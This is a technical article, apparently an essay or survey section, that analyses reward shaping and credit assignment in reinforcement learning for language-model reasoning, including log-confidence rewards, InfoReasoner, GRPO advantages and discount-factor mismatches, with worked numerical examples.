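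The threshold also depends on the length of the answer. MIG divides by the number of tokens, which would halve the log differences for a two-token answer and double the threshold to about 0.44. For a ten-token answer, the threshold would be about 2.2. A weight that is safe for one method or dataset may therefore be too large for another.

Whether the log reward favours the more accurate strategy also depends on how the model chooses its answers. Yoon and colleagues sample solutions at a temperature of 1.0 during training but test the trained models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If a whole answer has a probability above 0.5, each of its tokens does too, so greedy decoding will write that answer. If the model sampled its reasoning and then chose the answer greedily, B would be right every time and A only 80% of the time, so the log reward would favour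 the more accurate strategy. The log reward conflicts with the accuracy of sampled answers, which the outcome reward measures during training.

### Why use logarithms at all?

Logarithms are useful where the plain probability gives almost no signal. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.002 increases p_T by 0.001 but ℓ_T by 0.693. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares the two kinds of reward, points out that a model does not learn with VeriFree if it starts with an almost-zero probability of reaching the reference answer.

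Long answers have the same problem. A reference answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 7 in 10 billion, but its logarithm is a manageable −21.1. For this reason, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) considers log-probability rewards generally more practical for long references.

A small increase in a very low probability counts for a lot. This helps on hard questions, where the increase may be the first sign of progress, but it also produces the conflict between A and B, because a slightly less confident failure on an easy question counts for a lot too.

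### When the two goals agree

The conflict between A and B disappears if some policy ends every solution with a probability of 1 for the correct answer. The log confidence ℓ_T is then always 0, its maximum, which it reaches only when p_T = 1. If the model samples its answer from that distribution, its accuracy is also 1. This policy maximizes both E[R] and E[ℓ_T], so it is the best policy at any positive λ, and only a policy that also has p_T = 1 for every solution can match it.

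A policy that could write any text in response to any question could always reach the answer in this way. If policies were this unrestricted, the surviving term would change the ranking of imperfect policies but not which policy is best. The theorem gives a stronger guarantee, that shaping preserves the whole ranking.

The rest of the ranking matters because a real model's policy is imperfect. The model also shares its parameters across questions, which creates the same trade-off between questions. With five questions, training could bring four to 0.99 and leave the fifth at 0.001, or it could bring all five to 0.60. These options correspond to strategies A and B, with questions in place of solutions, and the threshold for λ is the same.

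If the checker accepts more than one form of an answer, a policy can have perfect accuracy without perfect log confidence. A policy that writes "1.6" half the time and "8/5" the other half is always right, but its log confidence in "1.6" is only −0.693. The extra reward favours a policy that always writes "1.6", which narrows the set of best policies without reducing accuracy.

### InfoReasoner's gains telescope in theory but not in training

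Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, introduce InfoReasoner, a method for training models that search for documents before they answer. Its theory starts from the model's belief state b, a probability distribution over possible answers, and a measure of uncertainty U. One such measure is entropy, which is zero when a single answer has all the probability. The information gain of a step is the amount by which U falls, and one of their propositions says that these gains telescope:

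total gain = U(b_0) − U(b_T)

In the sum of per-step confidence gains, the intermediate values cancel for any sequence of beliefs, even if the model doesn't update them rationally. The separate proposition that the expected gain is never negative does assume rational updating.

But this total rewards low uncertainty at the end, and a model can also become certain of a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues recognise the problem and train on a different quantity, which they clearly distinguish from the theoretical one. It uses the probability of the correct answer, in any wording that means the same:

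r_t = log p(correct, given the question and the evidence from step t) − log p(correct, given the question alone)

The rewards don't telescope because the second term is the same at every step, rather than the confidence after the previous step. For the confidences in the running example, the formula gives 0.693, −0.693, 1.386 and 2.197. These add up to 3.584 instead of 2.197, and the sum still depends on every intermediate confidence.

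The published algorithm also departs from a telescoping sum because it scores the documents from each search with the question but without the documents from earlier searches. In an example analyzed by Hu and colleagues, the question is where the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed. One document identifies the band as Buzzcocks, and another gives the place where Buzzcocks were formed. The gain from both documents together was larger than the sum of their separate gains, so scoring them separately leaves out part of the joint gain. The two gains would add up exactly to the joint gain if the program scored the second document with the first already in context.

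InfoReasoner then averages r_t over the searches, multiplies the average by λ and adds it to the outcome reward. This can favour stopping early, even if each measurement took all the earlier documents into account. Suppose one solution searches once and raises the confidence from 0.10 to 0.80. Another searches twice, rising first to 0.20 and then to 0.90. If the final confidence is also the chance of a correct answer, the second solution is better. At λ = 0.6, the best of the six values that Hu and colleagues tried, the expected rewards are

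one search: 0.80 + 0.6 × 2.079 = 2.05

two searches: 0.90 + 0.6 × (0.693 + 2.197)/2 = 1.77

The single search has the higher reward because the average includes the low confidence after the first of the two searches. With a telescoping sum, the two searches would have the higher reward, at 2.22.

The difference between theory and training is limited in practice, because InfoReasoner allowed at most two searches per solution during training and the two formulas agree when there is only one. According to the appendix, a program could save computation by reusing the previous step's value as the baseline. That would restore the telescoping sum if evidence accumulated from one search to the next, but neither the reward formula nor the published algorithm does this. The telescoping proposition is therefore true but does not describe the reward that trained the model.

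### A claim of policy invariance that leaves out the final potential

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, make a stronger claim about a reward for the quality of reasoning. They train a Thinking Reward Model on pairs of correct solutions, so that it gives higher scores to reasoning that is better organised, more coherent and less repetitive. If q is this score, converted to a number between 0 and 1, the reward for a solution is

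r = R(1 − α + αq)

with α = 0.2. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on the quality of its reasoning. Their theorem states that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as R alone.

The proof presents the quality bonus as a sum of potential differences. The potential of a prefix is its quality score if the final answer turns out to be correct, and 0 otherwise. The bare question has a score of 0. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, leaving γ^T times the final score for a correct solution. This discounted terminal potential differs from one solution to another.

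The proof then uses the Bellman equation to argue that the bonus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. For a task that ends, this argument works only if the final potential is zero. Zhang and colleagues cite Müller and Kudenko to support potential-based shaping, but Müller and Kudenko state this requirement.

A counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose two policies always give the correct answer, but one has a quality score of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Both are optimal under R alone, each with a return of 1. Under the new reward, their returns are 0.98 and 0.86, so only the first can still be optimal.

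A limited model may also lose accuracy, because a less accurate policy can have a higher return. A policy that is right 90% of the time with a quality score of 0.3 has a return of 0.774, while one that is right 80% of the time with a score of 0.9 has a return of 0.784.

This distortion has a limit, unlike the one from the log confidence. A correct answer always earns between 0.8 and 1, so a less accurate policy can outrank a more accurate one only if its accuracy is more than 80% of the other's. For an unrestricted policy, a weaker version of the theorem holds. Its best choice is always the correct solution with the highest score, so any policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under R, but the reverse is not true.

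The proof's second gap is that the potential of a prefix depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which the prefix alone does not determine. The Bellman part of the proof avoids this by dropping the correctness condition and using the quality score alone, which is not the reward used in training. The gap is easy to close by giving every unfinished prefix a potential of 0 and every complete solution its conditional score. But the terminal potential is then the entire bonus, so setting it to zero to satisfy the theorem would remove the bonus.

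Removing this change to the goal would defeat the purpose of the quality score. Zhang and colleagues argue in a second theorem that the score helps because R gives all correct solutions the same reward, so training on R alone doesn't favor a concise proof over a rambling one. When all eight solutions in a GRPO group are correct, their advantages under R are zero, and adding the same bonus to each would leave them at zero. The quality score changes the update only because it rewards some correct solutions more than others, which makes the quality of the reasoning a goal in its own right.

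## If only the endpoints count, what can step-by-step confidence rewards add?

When rewards arrive step by step, training usually credits each step with its return-to-go. In the algebra example, the second step, which dropped the minus sign, gets 1.504, the sum of the gains from step 2 onwards. On average, this credit has the same effect on training as a single reward at the end, even though it seems specific to the second step.

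### The earlier confidence acts as a baseline

With γ = 1 and a weight of 1 on the gains, the return-to-go from step k is

G_k = R + C_k + C_(k+1) + … + C_T = R + ℓ_T − ℓ_(k−1)

The first two terms, R + ℓ_T, form an endpoint reward. The last term, ℓ_(k−1), is the log confidence before step k. It depends only on text the model has already written, so it is a baseline, and subtracting it does not change the expected update.

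To see why, let π(a|s) be the probability that the model writes step a after prefix s, and let ∇ be the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. A policy-gradient update multiplies ∇ log π(a|s) by the credit for the step. If every possible next step gets the same credit b, the average update is

b × Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b × Σ ∇π(a|s) = b × ∇1 = 0

The sum runs over all possible next steps, whose probabilities always add to 1. Suppose the model writes a correct step with probability 0.7 and a wrong one with probability 0.3, and a single parameter sets the log-odds between them. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.3 for the correct step and −0.7 for the wrong one. If both steps receive equal credit, the average update to the parameter is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

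The step-by-step reward therefore has the same expected policy gradient as R + ℓ_T alone. A program could credit the second step of the example with R + 1.504 (the return-to-go), R + 2.197 (the total for the whole solution) or R − 0.105 (the endpoint reward with no baseline). All three give the same expected update, because they differ only by amounts that do not depend on the second step.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result for a reward computed from a fine-tuned model's token probabilities. The potential used there is zero at the end of the text, so the expected gradient equals that of the original task reward. With confidence-gain rewards, the final log confidence ℓ_T is not zero, so it stays in the objective as a second outcome reward.

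The equality holds on average over many samples, but not in every batch. Outcome-only GRPO gives every token in a solution the same weight, while the return-to-go gives different steps different weights. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that the sampled update from potential-based shaping need not match any reweighting of whole solutions.

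An outcome reward can also credit steps in the same solution differently when solutions share an opening. Suppose three of the eight solutions in a group start with the same text, and two of these three are the only correct ones in the group. The group mean is 0.25, so without division by the standard deviation, the three solutions' advantages are +0.75, +0.75 and −0.25. The shared text gets their sum, 1.25, which equals 3 × (2/3 − 1/4). This is the same as crediting the shared text, in each of the three solutions, with their success rate minus the group mean. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove this equivalence in general for training with one update per batch and a loss averaged over tokens. They also found that shared openings were common in real training runs. After a solution diverges from all the others, however, its remaining steps all get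 the same credit, based on its own outcome.

That leaves three ways for confidence gains to improve on the outcome reward. The endpoint ℓ_T can rank solutions that R scores equally. The baseline can make updates less noisy. A method can also break the equivalence, so that intermediate confidence changes the expected update. This biases the update relative to the endpoint reward, which may help or harm.

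### A graded endpoint when every answer is wrong

If the model solves a question 5% of the time, a group of eight solutions has a 66% chance of containing no correct answer. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is 92%. When a group has no correct answer, every advantage in it is zero, so the outcome reward gives GRPO no training signal.

The final log confidence still varies. Suppose four wrong solutions end with probabilities of 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.10 for the reference answer. After subtraction of the group mean, their log confidences give these advantages:

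| Solution | p_T | ℓ_T | Advantage from R | Advantage from ℓ_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | −6.908 | 0 | −1.727 |
| B | 0.001 | −6.908 | 0 | −1.727 |
| C | 0.01 | −4.605 | 0 | +0.576 |
| D | 0.10 | −2.303 | 0 | +2.878 |

Training now makes the text of solution D more probable. This helps if higher final confidence means the reasoning came closer to a correct solution. In a group of correct solutions, the differences in final log confidence are usually much smaller. For instance, final probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99 give a difference of only 0.01.

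This benefit needs only one confidence measurement, at the end of each solution. Measuring confidence after earlier steps adds nothing to the ranking. In their main results, Yoon and colleagues compare the step-by-step version of PACR with Dr. GRPO and Sparse-PACR, neither of which uses ℓ_T as an endpoint reward. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the graded endpoint from that of the step-by-step credit in any improvement.

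Potentials based on sampled answers, such as the one in SHAPE, are less informative on very hard questions. If the chance of success from a prefix is 1 in 1,000, all eight sampled answers will be wrong 99% of the time, and the potential will be zero. A log-probability can still distinguish a chance of 0.001 from one of 0.002.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, showed this problem on a graph puzzle. The graph has ten branches of ten nodes each leading out from a centre, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, never produced a correct path. They trained it with Dr. GRPO and, separately, with VinePPO, which scores a step by sampling continuations from before and after it. No continuation succeeded, so the estimated change in value was zero at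 every step. VinePPO's success rate was still zero after about five times as much training time as Dr. GRPO.

When trained on equal numbers of hard puzzles and easier ones with five branches of five nodes, the model eventually learned to solve the hard ones with the outcome reward alone. Adding puzzles with only two branches, or with branches of only two nodes, did not help, because the model learned shortcuts that fail on larger graphs. None of the methods tested used the probability of a reference answer, so the experiment does not show whether a log-confidence reward would have worked.

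A graded reward can also come from partial answers that a program can check. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) breaks hard problems into sub-questions with hidden reference answers, and counts a sub-answer only if all the earlier ones are correct. With three sub-questions, each sub-answer that counts earns 1/6, and the main answer earns 1/2 if it and all three sub-answers are correct. Two solutions that both miss the main answer can therefore get different scores, such as 1/6 and 1/3. After this stage of training, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 55.8% for outcome-only GRPO. However, the reference sub-answers are extra supervision that a confidence probe doesn't have.

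*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) fills the same gap with scores from a language model that judges the reasoning. It reports that GRPO needs fewer training steps to reach a given success rate with these scores.

When all the solutions in a group have the same outcome, scoring the steps within each solution does not necessarily help. Singh and colleagues selected problems on which 89% of groups had identical outcomes, and added a step reward based on sampled continuations. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points with the outcome reward and fell by 1.7 points with the step reward. This is weak evidence because there were only three training runs of each kind. The experiment also did not test a graded endpoint, because the step rewards summed to zero within each solution and so did not favor one whole solution over another.

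### When does the baseline reduce noise?

The return-to-go depends partly on luck, because a later careless mistake or lucky recovery can change the outcome whether or not the current step was good. If the confidence before a step predicts how the solution will end, subtracting it removes the predictable part of the endpoint reward, leaving a remainder that depends more on the step itself and what follows.

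A baseline of the wrong size does the opposite. Suppose half the solutions in a group continue from a promising prefix and average an endpoint reward 1 above the group mean, while the other half continue from a poor prefix and average 1 below it. Luck in the later steps adds a variance of 1. The table shows the variance of the credit for different baselines.

| Baseline after a promising prefix | Baseline after a poor prefix | Variance of the credit |
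|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 |
| +2 | −2 | 2 |
| +3 | −3 | 5 |
| −1 | +1 | 5 |

The baseline removes the most noise when it equals the expected endpoint reward. A baseline twice that size removes no noise, and one three times that size adds as much noise as a baseline of the correct size but the wrong sign.

For confidence gains with weight λ, the endpoint reward is Y = R + λℓ_T and the baseline is X = λℓ_(k−1). The variance of the credit is

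Var(Y − X) = Var(Y) + Var(X) − 2 Cov(Y, X)

This is smaller than Var(Y) only if Cov(Y, X)/Var(X) is greater than 1/2, which means the endpoint reward must be higher by more than 0.5 on average when the baseline is higher by 1. This condition is only a guide, because the noise in the actual update also depends on how strongly each step's probability responds to the parameters.

Confidence gains often add noise when solutions recover from low confidence. Suppose half the solutions in a group have a confidence of 0.05 after step 2 and the other half 0.40, but all of them end with a correct answer and a confidence of 0.90. The endpoint reward is the same for every solution, so subtracting the group mean leaves no learning signal. With confidence gains at λ = 1, the return-to-go at step 3, excluding R, is 2.890 for the first half and 0.811 for the second. The update therefore reinforces the third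 step in the first half and discourages it in the second, although all the solutions did equally well. These effects would average out with many sampled third steps per prefix, but a GRPO group usually has only one solution for each prefix, so they remain as noise.

Wang and colleagues found an encouraging rank correlation between log confidence and success rate, but rank correlation ignores scale, so this result doesn't settle whether the baseline helps. They also pooled prefixes from different problems, so some of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems, which GRPO already removes by subtracting the group mean.

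A program could use R + λℓ_T as the endpoint reward and subtract cℓ_(k−1), with c estimated from earlier batches. The expected update would be the same for any such c, so the program could choose c solely to reduce noise. When the gains themselves are the rewards, c has to equal λ.

### Crediting a step with its own gain

A method can use the single gain C_k as the advantage of step k instead of the return-to-go. The two choices give very different results in the algebra example. The table leaves out R, which would add 1 to every entry in the last column if the sampled answer is correct.

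| Step | What it does | Single gain C_k | Return-to-go ℓ_4 − ℓ_(k−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets up the equation | +0.693 | +2.197 |
| 2 | Drops a minus sign | −1.386 | +1.504 |
| 3 | Corrects the error | +2.079 | +2.890 |
| 4 | Works out the result | +0.811 | +0.811 |

The return-to-go reinforces the dropped minus sign because this solution recovered from it, while the single gain discourages the error immediately. The single gain therefore seems to be the better credit, and it is better for one particular potential.

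Let V(s) be the probability that the current policy reaches a correct answer from prefix s. The exact advantage of a step is the expected outcome after taking it, minus the expected outcome before. On text, step k leads to exactly one prefix, s_k, and the outcome reward comes only at the end. The expected outcome after the step is therefore V(s_k), and

A_k = V(s_k) − V(s_(k−1))

So if the potential is the current policy's success probability, the one-step difference is the exact advantage.

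The return-to-go reaches the same value on average. Suppose the probabilities in the example are success probabilities, so that the second step lowers V from 0.20 to 0.05. With V as the baseline, the step's credit is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 when the solution ends correctly and −0.20 when it doesn't. After the mistake, only one solution in twenty ends correctly, so the average credit is

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × (−0.20) = −0.15

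This is also the one-step difference, 0.05 − 0.20. The credit in the table is positive because the sample happened to include a rare recovery. Over many samples, the return-to-go also discourages the mistake, but the one-step difference does so from a single sample because it excludes the randomness of later steps.

### What goes wrong with other potentials

Most potentials are only approximations to V. Write Φ = V + e, where e is the error of the potential at each prefix. The one-step difference is then

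Φ_k − Φ_(k−1) = A_k + e_k − e_(k−1)

The error before the step, e_(k−1), is a baseline and has no effect on average. The error after the step, e_k, depends on what the model wrote, so it generally changes the expected update unless it is the same for every possible next step. With the return-to-go, the errors between the current prefix and the end cancel, so only the final potential can bias the update.

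Because of this, the single gain can penalize a step that helps later. Suppose a model introduces a substitution that raises its chance of solving the problem from 0.30 to 0.60. A forced answer right after the substitution is harder because the algebra is half finished, and the reference-answer confidence falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The single gain is −0.693, so training discourages a useful step. If the solution later reaches a confidence of 0.90, the return-to-go correctly credits the substitution with +1.504, the same amount it wrongly gave to the dropped minus sign.

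The logarithm also distorts the reward, even if p_k is exactly the success probability. Suppose two next steps are equally likely and lead from a success probability of 0.50 to 0.90 or 0.10. Their advantages are +0.40 and −0.40. At another point in training, two equally likely next steps lead from 0.02 to 0.03 or 0.01, with advantages of +0.01 and −0.01. The choice at 0.50 matters 40 times as much for accuracy. Once the average is subtracted, however, the log gains are ±1.10 in the first case and ±0.55 in the second, a ratio of only 2. The better step still has the higher gain in both cases, but training gives the prefix at 0.02 far more weight than its effect on accuracy justifies.

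### Whose success probability?

Classical work on shaping often aims for a potential equal to the optimal value V*, the expected return under the best possible policy. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) call this potential optimal for credit assignment because only mistakes then have a negative expected reward. They train a network to approximate it across related tasks.

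For written reasoning, V* is much less useful. The best possible policy could start again after the missing minus sign and still reach the right answer, as long as enough length remained. V* would therefore be close to 1 after almost any prefix, and almost every difference would be close to zero. The current policy's success probability is more informative because that policy often fails to recover from mistakes.

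Kazemnejad and colleagues brought this idea to language-model reasoning in 2024 with VinePPO. The method estimates V before and after each step by sampling continuations from each prefix, and uses the difference as the advantage. According to Singh and colleagues, it used nine continuations per step and reached the peak accuracy of PPO, an older training algorithm with a learned value model, in as little as a third of the time. Prakash and Buvanesh also tested it on a small version of their graph puzzle, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time. VinePPO needed fewer training iterations than Dr. GRPO, as one would expect from a less noisy estimate of the same advantage, but each iteration took longer.

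*Rewarding Progress*, by Setlur and colleagues (2024), adds a reward for each step to the outcome reward. A step's reward is the change it makes in the probability that a second policy, called the prover, will succeed. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) reports that the method was 8% more accurate than training on outcomes alone and five to six times as efficient.

Using a prover's value change to credit a step deliberately biases the update, because that change generally differs from the advantage under the current policy. The bias depends on crediting each step with only its own one-step change. If a program summed the changes into a return-to-go, the prover's intermediate values would again act only as a baseline.

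The method also needs a suitable prover. Prakash and Buvanesh explain that a very strong prover succeeds after both good and bad steps, while a very weak one fails after both. They tried two provers on the hard graph puzzle, with accuracies of about 65% and 85%. These gave non-zero step advantages roughly 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, but the trained model still never solved the puzzle, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the policy in training. A group with no outcome signal therefore needs a signal that favours steps the current policy can build on.

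### One-step credit against a baseline in practice

Singh and colleagues tested both uses of a value estimate with the same learned critic, a model that predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal activations. One version credited each segment with the change in predicted value, and the other subtracted the predicted value from the final reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with 24 random seeds and compared the results with outcome-only GRPO.

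| Use of the critic | Accuracy difference at equal generated tokens | Accuracy difference at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| One-step change | −0.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Baseline | +0.7 points | −0.7 points |

The baseline version did slightly better, although the one-step version had appeared more efficient in a test on fixed batches. Errors in the critic could explain this, since they bias the one-step version but not the baseline. The study did not isolate that cause, and the differences are small. Fitting the critic increased training time by almost a quarter, which more than offset the baseline's advantage.

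Sampling continuations took far more compute. With four continuations at each of five cuts in a solution, rewarding one-step value changes scored 1.5 points higher than outcome-only GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations accounted for 91% of all generated tokens, and at equal training time the method scored 7.8 points lower. A confidence probe avoids this extra generation by scoring a known answer, but it replaces the success probability with a proxy.

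In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues varied the weight of the sampled step reward. At low weights, accuracy was equivalent to that of outcome-only GRPO within 3 points. At a high weight, it ended 12.4 points lower. The part of the update that no reweighting of whole solutions could produce still pointed in almost the same direction as an independent estimate of the accuracy gradient, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.969 on every batch they checked. But the randomness of the model's output more than doubled, and the model moved about 30 times as far from its starting policy as at a low weight. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimizing the step reward. A step reward can therefore push the model in the right direction on each batch checked and still make it worse if the weight is too large.

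## What happens when the discount factor does not match?

The intermediate confidences cancel only if a program uses the same discount factor inside each step reward and in the sum over steps. Discounting only the sum, which PACR's return formula allows, gives too much weight to confidence early in a solution. If a program discounts only inside the rewards, every step carries a penalty or bonus that depends on the current confidence. SHAPE does this deliberately to make solutions shorter.

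### Plain gains in a discounted sum

PACR rewards step k with the plain gain ℓ_k − ℓ_(k−1) and then adds up the gains with a discount factor γ. For three steps, the sum is

(ℓ_1 − ℓ_0) + γ(ℓ_2 − ℓ_1) + γ²(ℓ_3 − ℓ_2) = −ℓ_0 + (1 − γ)ℓ_1 + γ(1 − γ)ℓ_2 + γ²ℓ_3

For T steps, the sum is

(1 − γ)(ℓ_1 + γℓ_2 + … + γ^(T−2) ℓ_(T−1)) + γ^(T−1) ℓ_T − ℓ_0

The weights on ℓ_1 to ℓ_T are positive and add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the log confidence along the solution, minus the starting value ℓ_0. In the algebra example with γ = 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.729. The weighted average is −0.582, and subtracting ℓ_0 gives 1.721 instead of 2.197.

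The final confidence still has most of the weight in a solution of four steps, but its share shrinks quickly as solutions get longer:

| Steps | Weight of ℓ_T at γ = 0.99 | At γ = 0.95 | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.006 |

PACR starts a new step at almost every sentence, so a solution can easily have dozens of steps. Yoon and colleagues report weights of 0.9 for the outcome advantage and 0.1 for the confidence advantage, but their October 2025 paper gives no value for γ. There was no mismatch if they used γ = 1, but if they used γ = 0.9, the final confidence had almost no influence on the credit for the opening steps of a long solution.

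Using the matching reward, γℓ_k − ℓ_(k−1), would remove the intermediate terms but not the final one. The total would be γ^T ℓ_T − ℓ_0, which depends on the number of steps. Jenner and colleagues therefore compare only trajectories of equal length when they define path independence for finite trajectories. Suppose a wrong solution ends with a probability of 0.001 for the correct answer. At γ = 0.9, its final term is −4.53 after four steps but only −0.84 after twenty, so a failing model would get a higher total reward by writing more steps. Setting the final potential to zero, as Grześ proposed, removes this incentive too.

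### Early confidence and useful detours

Suppose two solutions each have ten steps. In the first, confidence rises from 0.10 to 0.60 at the first step and stays there. In the second, it stays at 0.10 for nine steps of derivation, then rises to 0.95 at the last. Without discounting, their total gains are 1.792 and 2.251, so the second scores higher. With γ = 0.9, the first solution's total is still 1.792, but the second's falls to 0.872.

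If the final confidence equals the probability of a correct answer, the expected outcome reward is 0.35 higher for the derivation, while the total discounted gain is 0.92 higher for the early jump. With an undiscounted outcome reward, the early jump therefore has the higher expected return when the weight λ on the gains exceeds 0.38.

Discounting also penalizes any temporary fall in confidence. At γ = 0.9, the loss of 1.386 from the dropped minus sign has a weight of 0.9 and the recovery a weight of 0.81, which leaves a net penalty of 0.125. That is reasonable for a mistake, but a useful substitution can also lower confidence for a while, and a dip of the same size and timing gets the same penalty. The penalty grows with the length of the dip. If the model takes ten steps to regain the lost confidence, the discounted recovery makes up only 35% of the discounted loss.

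A permanent drop in confidence reduces the return less the later it happens. A drop from 0.10 to 0.001 reduces the return by 4.605 in the first step but by only 1.784 in the tenth. The discount that rewards early progress therefore also rewards delaying a step that would reveal a failed approach.

The incentive for early confidence matters because early commitment can be a sign of poor reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes commit to an answer early and use the remaining text to rationalise it, and that this strongly predicts flawed reasoning across tasks and model sizes. The finding applies only indirectly to PACR, because it covers early commitment to any answer, right or wrong, while PACR's gains rise only with confidence in the reference answer. But a model that guessed the right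 answer at once and then wrote a justification would still have a high discounted total.

### Why a steeper discount can still be useful

In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), Schulman and colleagues deliberately introduced the same mismatch in a now widely used method for estimating advantages, which they interpret as reward shaping. The method uses an estimate V of the expected return as the potential and adds γV(s′) − V(s) to each reward. It then sums the shaped rewards using a discount factor smaller than γ, which shortens the horizon over which later events affect the credit for a step.

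On text with γ = 1, let h be the steeper discount factor. The credit for step k is

(V_k − V_(k−1)) + h(V_(k+1) − V_k) + h²(V_(k+2) − V_(k+1)) + …

where the last value is the actual outcome R. This is PACR's discounted return with V in place of log confidence. When h = 0, each step gets only its own one-step change in value. When h = 1, the sum telescopes to R − V_(k−1), the outcome minus a baseline.

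If V is the current policy's exact success probability, h does not change the expected credit. From a prefix with a 0.40 chance of success, the chance after the next step may be higher or lower, but it averages 0.40. The later differences therefore average zero, and shrinking them only removes noise. If V is an estimate, a smaller h makes the credit less noisy, but the estimate's errors affect the update more.

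Log confidence does not have this property. Suppose p_k is exactly the success probability, and a step from 0.40 leads equally often to 0.70 or 0.10. The average of p_k stays at 0.40, but the average of ℓ_k falls from −0.916 to −1.330. Later gains then have a non-zero average, and discounting them changes the expected update.

So a discount in PACR could still reduce noise, but it would introduce a bias towards early confidence. In the algebra example, the credit for dropping the minus sign falls from 1.504 at γ = 1 to 1.142 at γ = 0.9. It becomes negative below about γ = 0.55, where the later recovery in confidence no longer outweighs the immediate drop. A discount that discourages this mistake would also discourage the useful substitution.

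### Discounted differences in a plain sum

Now suppose the program puts γ inside each step reward but adds up the rewards without discounting. The sum is

(γΦ_1 − Φ_0) + (γΦ_2 − Φ_1) + … + (γΦ_T − Φ_(T−1)) = Φ_T − Φ_0 − (1 − γ)(Φ_1 + Φ_2 + … + Φ_T)

The first two terms give the usual total. The remaining terms subtract (1 − γ)Φ_k for each step, where Φ_k is the potential that the step reaches. The table shows the effect on the algebra example at γ = 0.9, using either probability or log probability as the potential.

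| k | p_k | γp_k − p_(k−1) | ℓ_k | γℓ_k − ℓ_(k−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | +0.080 | −1.609 | +0.854 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.155 | −2.996 | −1.087 |
| 3 | 0.40 | +0.310 | −0.916 | +2.171 |
| 4 | 0.90 | +0.410 | −0.105 | +0.821 |
| Total | | +0.645 | | +2.760 |
| Total at γ = 1 | | +0.800 | | +2.197 |

With plain probability, subtracting a fraction of the probability lowers the total from 0.80 to 0.645. With log probability, the same formula raises the total from 2.197 to 2.760, because log probabilities are negative and subtracting a fraction of them adds to the reward.

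The difference between plain and log probability is clearest for an idle step, which leaves the model's confidence unchanged. At a confidence of 0.05, an idle step earns a reward of −0.005 with plain probability and 0.30 with log probability. Ten such steps earn 3.0 with log probability, more than the total gain of the whole algebra solution. The log-probability bonus per idle step is 0.69 at a confidence of 0.001 and only 0.01 at 0.90, so the model earns most by writing at length while it is unsure. It loses no reward by letting its confidence fall if the confidence recovers before the end, because the fall and the recovery cancel in the rest of the sum.

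Adding a constant to the potential can reverse the sign of the reward for an idle step. If log probabilities never fall below −7, for example, adding 7 makes them all nonnegative. An idle step at a confidence of 0.05 would then receive a reward of −0.40 instead of 0.30. The constant doesn't affect undiscounted gains, and with matched discounting and a zero final potential it doesn't change the ranking of policies either. With this mismatch, however, it determines whether the model is rewarded or penalized for extra steps. Anyone who adapts SHAPE's formula to log confidence would have to choose the constant carefully.

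### How SHAPE charges for length

Ai and colleagues use the fraction of correct forced answers as the potential. This potential lies between 0 and 1, so the extra term in SHAPE is a penalty. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, used sixteen segments per solution instead of eight. The eight forced answers at each boundary reuse the stored computation for the text they share. Going from one segment to eight increased training computation by a factor of only 1.17.

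The discount factor depends on the number of tokens in the segment, L_k:

γ_k = max(γ_min, 1 − (L_k/L_ref)(1 − γ_min))

Ai and colleagues set γ_min to 0.9. They choose the reference length L_ref by hand and do not list it in their table of training settings. If L_ref were 500 tokens, the factor would be 0.98 for a segment of 100 tokens, 0.95 for one of 250 tokens, and 0.9 for any segment of 500 tokens or more.

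The advantage of segment k is

A_k = R + α(γ_k Φ_k − Φ_(k−1))

with α = 0.3. The program then multiplies A_k by a weight for each token. Tokens where the model was more uncertain than usual for the segment get a larger weight, and a token with average uncertainty keeps A_k unchanged.

To explain the formula, Ai and colleagues split the shaping term into the gain in potential and a "reasoning tax". The exact split is

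γ_k Φ_k − Φ_(k−1) = (Φ_k − Φ_(k−1)) − (1 − γ_k)Φ_k

The paper's main text approximates the tax by using the potential before the segment instead of the one after it. This understates the tax on large improvements. When the potential rises from 0.05 to 0.40 at γ_k = 0.9, the approximation gives a tax of 0.005, but the exact tax is 0.04.

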